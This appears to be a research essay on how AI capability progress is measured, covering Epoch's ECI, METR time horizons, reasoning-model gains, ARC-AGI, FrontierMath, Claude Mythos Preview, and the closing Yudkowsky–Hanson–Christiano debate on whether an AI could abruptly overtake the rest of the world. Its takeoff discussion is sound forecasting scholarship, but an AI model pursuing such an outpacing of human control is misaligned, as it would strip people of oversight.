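The faster pace has had a much larger effect than the initial jump. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for other models. If we extend the slower line to June 2026, the gap grows to about 18 points, of which about 13 come from the difference in slope. In the terms used for technological records, general capability has shown one modest discontinuity and a sizeable acceleration.

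The comparison can also be made using only the order of the models' scores. GPT-4.5, the first non-reasoning model to pass o1-mini's score, came five and a half months later. Stretching the scale wouldn't change that delay. Its exact length is uncertain because the intervals around the two scores overlap, but it supports the view that reasoning models moved the frontier forward by months rather than decades.

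Scores have risen further since. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra continued the existing trend. The line Epoch fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 passes 166 in late September, and its 90% prediction interval includes 166 for any release date that autumn. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 have since taken the top two places.

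Scores published on different dates aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so each new result can slightly change the estimates for old models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in the Epoch AI data for December 2025 and 153.06 in the September 2026 data, though the model had not changed. The newest benchmarks are part of the reason estimates change. When nearly all models do badly on a test, their scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. Better models later provide more useful scores. Epoch has also changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Differences of about a point between tables therefore deserve little attention.

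### What a single number hides

The ECI rates each model with one number, as if a model that is better at one thing were better at everything. That isn't true, but the ECI still predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch in which a second factor accounted for much of the variation that the first did not. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weaker vision and maths.

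Epoch now publishes separate scores for maths and software. A maths score of 170 means that a model does as well on maths benchmarks as Epoch would expect from one with a general ECI of 170. GPT-6 Astra's maths score of 170 was a record, according to Lee, but its software score was only 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. At 14 points a year, the difference between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. The general index, which puts Astra first, would mislead an employer choosing between the two models for software work.

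These separate scores compare each model's strengths and weaknesses with those of other models. They can't show whether AI as a whole has advanced further in maths than in software, because Epoch scales both scores to the same level as the general index. If every model were very good at maths and very bad at calming angry clients, no model's profile would look unusual.

The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Epoch looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. Benchmark writers also tend to aim at what models can almost do, since a test on which every model scores zero can't rank them. The index therefore keeps gaining tasks that are slightly too hard for the best current models. This may be one reason the rise looks so even. The spread-out thresholds were an assumption in the model of a hundred office tasks, but people help create them in benchmarks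 through the tests they write and select. A large group of tasks that all need one missing skill may have little or no weight in the index until models begin to succeed at some of them.

A very large jump would be hard to measure. If a new model got nearly everything right on every existing benchmark, the ECI could show that it was better than its predecessors but not by how much. Researchers would have to write harder tests to find out.

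Ho and colleagues also say that maths and reasoning probably have too much weight. Their method counts benchmarks, so if someone split one maths test into two similar halves, it would count twice. A subject's weight in the index therefore depends partly on how many tests people have written for it. The index contains far more tests with definite right answers than tests of whether an assistant notices that a supplier has sent the wrong order.

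Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models. Epoch AI accepts this and says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps when a company reports only its best scores but not when it has trained for the tests.

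A direct check is to give models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch set for an employee. The tasks came from one small organisation, so the result is weak evidence about office work in general. But it does show that a model can have a record ECI score and still fall short in an ordinary job. A pass-or-fail standard also can't show how quickly models are approaching it.

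### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. In a simple form,

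$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has a horizon of five hours and β is 1, it completes 67% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours and 33% of those that take ten. It reaches 80% only on tasks that take an hour and a quarter or less. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for five hours. The five hours also refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes.

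METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible shift in 2024 to doubling every four months. In January, METR (2026) published a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, puts the recent trend at tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It expects the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of the computing budget.

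The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues found that their pooled scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks, so pooling evidently captures something that single tests miss. The agreement is weaker evidence about general competence, however, because both measures rely heavily on programming.

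The time-horizon scale is also unevenly spaced. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

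This could have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. In the METR figures collected by Epoch AI, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2023 and o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024, so the frontier crossed most of the easy stretch between those dates. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If o1's 39 minutes is accurate, even the bottom of that interval implies a doubling every four and a half months. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates come from different versions of the test, but it suggests that the easy stretch doesn't fully explain the fast growth.

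The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to account for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose times METR had to guess. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be affected if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

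### Why measurement is getting harder

When Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the supply of hard test tasks was already running out. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought that forecast was much too conservative. But Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had estimated the human times for many of them instead of measuring them. Models were also close to saturating the suite, so one or two more successes could change the estimate by many hours.

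Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing ten experts on a 5-minute task takes less than an hour of paid work, but timing them on a task that lasts a working month (160 hours) takes 1,600 hours. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it might already cover much of the new range of task lengths by the time METR had the results.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR had examined this subject inside Anthropic earlier that month in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than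 those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised by the results on open-ended work.

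These results fit the pattern in WeirdML, where progress was steadier outside the conditions that developers train for, but they come from a few tasks and measure ability at only one date. METR would have to repeat the same tests on later models to find out whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding, or equally fast from a lower start. Even then, the count of useful designs may stay at zero for a long time while the designs get better, as scores on long arithmetic problems did. Partial credit would help, but software can't award it here, so experienced researchers would have to judge how close each design came to being useful, and they may well disagree.

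## When one advance lifts many tasks at once

A pooled index that has risen evenly for years can still jump if a single advance lifts most of its tasks together. In the averaging formula, this depends on *r*, the correlation between gains on different tasks. Evidence about *r* can come from how scores vary from model to model and from what happened across many tests when an unusually strong model arrived.

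### The general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. When Epoch AI ranked models on pairs of benchmarks, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to such scores. This method weights the benchmarks so that the models' weighted totals capture as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the variation that remains. Each set of totals is called a component. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model's total is close to a plain average of its scores. Psychologists call a component like this in human test results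 a general factor. Ruan and colleagues reported something similar for language models in 2024.

The second component, which Burnham calls "Claudiness" (strong programming with weaker vision and maths), was barely stronger than random data would produce. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on it, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

A general factor could arise in two ways. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, maths, programming and computer use each take separate work, but customers want all three, so developers work on all three and the scores rise together.

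Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though they might buy that data even if it helped with other tasks too.

In a deep world, one good idea could improve performance on every task in a single release. The same jump in a contingent world would require many separate projects to succeed at once, or a surge in something they all use, such as computing power.

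### Correlated scores and correlated gains

A high correlation between scores is weak evidence about *r*. Epoch warns that release dates and training computation inflate its figures. Its time-horizon results cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and the newest of these would outscore the oldest on almost any test.

Suppose developers release one model a year for ten years, improving maths by 10 points in odd years and programming by 10 points in even years. Across the ten models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.94. The yearly gains have a correlation of −1, because each subject improves only in years when the other doesn't, and the average of the two scores rises by exactly 5 points every year. An analyst who put 0.94 into the averaging formula would expect large swings in the average's yearly gains, even though those gains are constant.

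Epoch's method of filling in missing scores may also make the general factor look stronger. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This assumes that models alike on some tests are alike on the rest.

Many scores can rise on the same day for separate reasons, because a new model combines everything its developer has improved since the last one. A better test is to change one thing in training and see what else improves.

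### What reasoning training lifted

Reasoning models came fairly close to being such a test. Developers make them by training an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its working on problems with known answers, software checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model can also spend longer on harder questions.

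The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, which makes the two useful to compare. In Epoch AI's data, V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, which followed 25 days later, has 139.7. The 90% intervals don't overlap. The 6.6-point gain is almost exactly the same size as o1-mini's lead over the previous record-holder in September 2024.

Google's reasoning model showed no clear advantage over its ordinary one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 136.2 in January 2025, and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.8 about two weeks later, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Reasoning training could therefore raise a broad index by several months' worth of progress, but it didn't always do so.

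### The leap of o3 on ARC-AGI

The most dramatic result came on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

On the ARC-AGI benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

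At the earlier rate of 5 points in four years, the rise to 75.7% would have taken 57 years. That figure is nearly meaningless, because extending a straight line from the flat part of an S-shaped curve always makes the steep part look improbably fast. It also leaves out programs built specially for the puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists one that scored 55.5% in 2024, and ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of cheap competition entries could reach 81%. Both figures are for a different hidden set of puzzles than the 75.7% score. The best score across all systems had therefore risen much less than the best score among general-purpose language models.

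Some of the preview's score was also specific to the test. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. By ARC Prize's later estimate, its two settings cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, versus roughly $5 to pay a person. The version customers received in April 2025 was a different model that had less computing power for each answer and had not been trained directly on the puzzles. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

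Too much changed between the two versions to tell how much each change contributed. But the released model still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, so most of the gain didn't depend on that special training or the enormous budget. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, the released model scored below 3%.

### FrontierMath and the tasks that moved little

OpenAI also announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The higher figure came from a version with more computing power. OpenAI may also have used better supporting software, and it tested o3 on 180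 problems while Epoch used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

The two tests had become famous because scores on them rose so sharply, but these leaps had little visible effect on the ECI, a general index that averages dozens of tests. The ECI record rose by 4.4 points in the four months between o1 and the released o3, or about 13 points a year, slightly below the trend for reasoning models.

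WeirdML, the unusual programming benchmark, showed no change of pace. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of unevenness in *ARC Prize 2025*. They argue that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task when the training data covers the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check whether an attempt worked. Olympiad maths and competitive programming meet both conditions. The paper describes the resulting range of tasks as much broader than what earlier language models could handle, but still fairly narrow compared with everything people do.

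### Where the two benchmarks stand now

Both benchmarks were once nearly impossible for AI systems and are now nearly solved. Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026.

Some of the gains needed no change to the model. Chollet and colleagues describe software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers on ARC-AGI-2. The model's score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The software was specific to this type of task, so the gain was largely confined to it.

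ARC-AGI-3, launched in 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. R&D World reports that every leading model ARC Prize tested at the launch scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. At the low effort setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with OpenAI's software.

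FrontierMath scores have also risen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% on Tier 4, the hardest section, up from 19%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces 98%.

The last step looks larger than it was because Epoch corrected the test in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June 2026 update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. So up to 19 of the original 50 were faulty, and a mathematician who answered every problem correctly might have scored as little as 62% on the old version.

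OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could have inflated its models' scores, but evidence from early 2026 doesn't suggest that it did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those Epoch withheld, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra leapt ahead on ARC-AGI-3, but its ECI of 166 was on trend for its release date. Its other gains were smaller than the ARC-AGI-3 leap. On long office-style assignments, Artificial Analysis (2026) rates it about 90 Elo points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

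### Claude Mythos Preview, task by task

Claude Mythos Preview is a more serious candidate for a jump across many tasks. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected partners access because of its skill in computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and with two rival models.

Percentages are hard to compare across these tests because some scores were already near the ceiling. The last column therefore compares the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. A rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and so does a rise from 80% to about 94%.

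| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Better of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Odds, Mythos Preview relative to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 55 times |
| GraphWalks (tracing links in very long inputs) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 21.4% | 6.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 80.6% | 3.7 times |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% | 3.1 times |
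| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 2.4 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 44.4% | 2.0 times |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 1.6 times |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 1.5 times |
| MMMLU (exams in 14 languages) | 91.1% | 92.7% | up to 93.6% | 1.2 times |

All 14 scores in Anthropic's main comparison rose, including several that the table leaves out. Such a consistent result would be unlikely if gains on different tests were unrelated. The median increase in the odds was about 2.7-fold, a good rough measure of the gain the tests shared.

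The jump on USAMO is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%, so Anthropic was mostly catching up, and the best score by any model rose 2.4 points. The olympiad also has only six problems, all of the same general kind, so a model that learns to write reliable proofs will improve on most of them at once. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, though the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. The contest took place after the model's training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the jump.

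The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 57.7% to 77.8%, a real advance. The models might have seen solutions to some software problems during training, so Anthropic repeated its comparisons without the problems it suspected. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The model struggled mostly with work that such tests don't cover. Only one of 18 Anthropic employees surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. They reported that it had trouble with things such as managing vague week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work.

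### How far above the trend it was

The AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, had risen steadily until Mythos Preview. To measure the change, Anthropic chose a date when the trend might have bent and divided the slope after that date by the slope before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6.

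The range is wide because a single model provides most of the evidence for a bend. Suppose the old trend rises by *g* points a year, and a new model stands *x* points above it. If the new line leaves the old one *T* years before that model's release, then

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{x}{gT}$$

If a model scores 6 points above a trend of 15 points a year, the ratio of the new pace to the old depends on when the break is dated. The ratio is 3.4 if the break comes two months before the model's release, 1.8 if it comes six months before, and 1.4 if it comes a full year before. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 more than four months before, so dating the break to Opus 4.6 gives a higher ratio. We can't tell from either ratio whether later models will keep up the pace.

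A model's distance above the earlier trend line is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the date of the break. Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above trend, a jump equal to about four and a half months of progress at the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 had been about 12 hours, with a very wide interval, so the gain could be anything from small to very large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had converted the AECI gain into a horizon of 87 hours, which METR's lower limit of 16 hours can't confirm or refute.

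The jump may have been larger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that April, was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. The seven-month estimate is higher than Mythos Preview's four and a half months on the AECI, but its interval includes that figure, and the two indexes measure different trends.

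### What could have caused the jump

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. Its staff interviewed the people responsible, who said that earlier AI models hadn't helped significantly. The company gave outside reviewers more detail but published none of it, so other researchers can't tell whether one discovery or several caused the jump.

A larger model is another likely cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That would be roughly normal for the industry's largest training runs by then, but it could still have been a big step for Anthropic. The article also mentions a leak about a new class of model larger than Opus.

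Increased size would explain why so many scores rose together, since a larger model learns more from its general training data. It would also explain a one-off jump, because a company can't move to a larger size class every two months.

The choice of tests could have exaggerated the result. The AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and Anthropic may have worked harder to improve on those than on public ones. Few of the tests were difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately, so its score has large error bars. The slope ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, but Anthropic still names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Public tests and Epoch's separate security index also show large gains, so I think internal benchmarks may have enlarged the jump but didn't create it.

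### What later releases showed

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 AECI point above the old trend, or less than a month of progress. If Mythos Preview's jump had come from a research idea that was easy to apply to any model, Opus 4.7 would have been a natural model to use it in, though nine days may have been too soon. This favours Mythos Preview's larger size as the explanation, but doesn't rule out research that worked best at that size.

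The rest of the Opus series improved at the usual rate. In Epoch's public data, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026 and Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, a gain of about 14 points a year. The public frontier also stayed on trend through Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September.

The public record looks smoother than it might because Mythos Preview isn't among the record-setting models in Epoch's series. If we assume that AECI and ECI points are the same size, adding Mythos Preview's gain of about 8 points to Opus 4.6's public score gives 163. Epoch's trend for all developers stood at about 159 in early April, so Mythos Preview would have been roughly three months ahead of it. Its lead over Anthropic's own trend was larger because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the two indexes aren't directly comparable, so this conversion is rough, but it shows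 how a company's leap can look smaller against the whole frontier.

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Extending the trend from before GPT-6 Astra to that date gives about 168, which would put the model around five months ahead. Some of this gap could come from the change in Epoch's method that Barry describes, if the older scores that define the trend were calculated differently.

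After Mythos Preview, the frontier returned to its old trend line for several months. Fable 5.2 is the first strong sign since then of a departure from that line, but a single point above it could mark either another temporary lead or the start of a steeper trend.

### How much was shared

The same three advances look very different on a single test and on a pooled index:

| Advance | Largest leap on one test | Lead over the earlier trend on a pooled index |
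|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1: 5% to 53% (released o3) | about 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | USAMO: 42.3% to 97.6% | about 4½ months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3: 0.5% to 62.7% | about zero |

Reasoning training is the strongest candidate for an advance that lifts many tasks at once. Comparing DeepSeek's two models suggests that adding it to the same base model could raise a broad index by more than 6 points, and progress has been faster since. The o3 preview's extra gains were task-specific, since much of them disappeared without the special training and huge computing budget.

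Nearly a third of Mythos Preview's rise on the AECI would have come in two months anyway. If we treat the median gain across the tests as the part they all shared, that part accounts for about a quarter of the gain on USAMO, measured in log-odds. This is approximate, because the same improvement in ability raises the odds more on some tests than on others. By the same standard, GPT-6 Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 was almost entirely specific to that test, and much of its size depended on the software that managed the model's memory.

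The value of *r* therefore seems to be well above zero but far from one. It is probably higher among tasks whose answers software can check, since developers can use the same training method on all of them. In an office, a new method might improve an AI assistant's bookkeeping and stock records in the same month, because both have totals that must agree. It is much less certain that the method would also help the assistant calm an angry client, and few of the tests in these indexes would show whether it did.

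## Whether general competence could arrive in one step

Reasoning training, the broadest single advance so far, moved the frontier of general ability forward by months, or by about two years measured against the slowest earlier trend. The next broad advance could be much larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed since 2008 about how large one could be, and AlphaGo Zero restarted their argument in 2017.

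### Centuries of Go knowledge

Yudkowsky and Hanson use "foom" to mean an AI system's abilities growing so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls that Hanson expected AI to advance through knowledge of particular fields and specialised components that many companies would develop and sell to each other. If so, no single design should matter much. Go looked like a field where accumulated knowledge mattered, since players had refined its openings and tactics for centuries and taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge, yet it was stronger than the earlier AlphaGo and had a simpler design.

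The speed impressed Yudkowsky too. In the 2008 debate, he had mostly argued that progress would become very fast once AI systems could improve themselves. Go programs went from amateur to far beyond professional strength in about two years without improving themselves in this way. He had lost money betting against progress that fast.

Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo Zero isn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. Someone on Hanson's side could say that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast learner has to collect slowly. Yudkowsky suspects this is an excuse, but it seems a serious limit on what we can learn from AlphaGo Zero. A computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one perfectly, but it can't simulate millions of conversations with an angry client and find out how each would really have ended.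 AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that programs can do without human expertise where practice is quick and scoring is automatic, but much of what people do at work doesn't meet those conditions.

### Hanson's tools

Hanson replied within days. He agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else's systems combined across a range of tasks as wide as the economy.

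Computer science already has many simple, general tools that outperform people, he pointed out, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. AlphaGo Zero is another. But most useful software combines many tools with a great deal of detail, and programmers struggle mainly with that complexity. Finding another good tool is therefore little evidence of how many are still missing.

Hanson had made an economic version of this argument after AlphaGo's first wins. He argued that one secret invention can transform a single product, but a country's economy depends on so many inventions that it grows much more steadily than any one firm. Software with near-human ability at almost every mental task would be closer in scope to a country's economy than to a single product. This argument applies the averaging from the hundred office tasks to inventions, and it has the same weakness, because it works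 only if the inventions don't depend heavily on each other.

Hanson also described how he could be wrong. Once people have enough simple tools, a few obvious combinations of them might be able to do almost any job, much as the forty office tasks all need the same missing skill. Whoever found the last missing tool would then gain an enormous advantage. Hanson doesn't expect this to happen, but he says neither view is easy to prove wrong. AlphaGo Zero showed that one tool was powerful, but it couldn't settle the question because it didn't show what else was ready to be combined with that tool.

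Hanson said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems with broad abilities. Language models are now the broadest artificial systems, and they only partly fit his view. A single network handles law, chemistry and programming, and its developers didn't have to build a separate component for each. But GPT-3's 175 billion parameters hold an enormous amount of detail, which it learned from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without examples of human play. Hanson seems to have been right that broad ability needs a lot of detail, but wrong that companies would have to assemble it piece by piece.

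### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's other main evidence comes from human evolution, which he and Christiano discuss at length in a dialogue (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly seven million years ago and still have very similar brains, yet only people build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have brought a huge range of skills at once. Our ancestors' brains evolved for things like chipping hand-axes and outwitting each other, but turned out to be capable of metallurgy and physics as well.

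It is hard to say how abrupt this was in terms that apply to AI. Without some way to convert evolutionary time into research time, "abrupt" could mean anything from a few days to several decades. Seven million years is about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems, and 1% of the seventy-year history of AI research is about eight months, but there is no good reason to convert the time this way.

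Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. In his view, selection steadily improves whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so it should improve more smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". AI Impacts makes a similar point and adds that if someone had bred apes for the things people are good at, they could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat worse versions of human abilities.

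Christiano adds that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose that intelligence is an ordinary technology, and let *p* be the probability that evolution would still have produced a sudden jump because it was selecting for something else. The jump then had a probability of at least *p* even if intelligence is ordinary. If intelligence is instead unusually prone to jumps, the probability was at most 1. So

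$$\frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{intelligence is jumpy})}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{intelligence is ordinary})} \le \frac{1}{p}$$

If *p* is 50%, the human case can at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy. If *p* is 5%, it could multiply them by up to twenty. Yudkowsky thinks explanations invented to excuse awkward evidence usually deserve a low probability, so he would choose a small *p*. The disagreement is over the value of *p*, which the formula doesn't determine.

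Yudkowsky has a stronger reply that doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. If a small change to an ape's brain produced so many skills, such a change is possible, and AI developers might find something similar. Christiano thinks they would find it early, because general problem-solving is so useful that they would accept a slow and expensive version of it. The first general systems would then be much weaker than people. Yudkowsky considers this very plausible but doubts it would leave the world much time, since a company with an exciting early result could soon run the system on a hundred times as much computing power.

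More computing power might also be the closest equivalent to what happened in human evolution, because human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees'. AI Impacts argues that if size alone explains the difference in ability, AI developers should see the benefits of size and pay for it long before they reach human level. The opportunity to benefit from size would then lead to a jump only if it appeared suddenly, for example through a new algorithm that made much better use of hardware.

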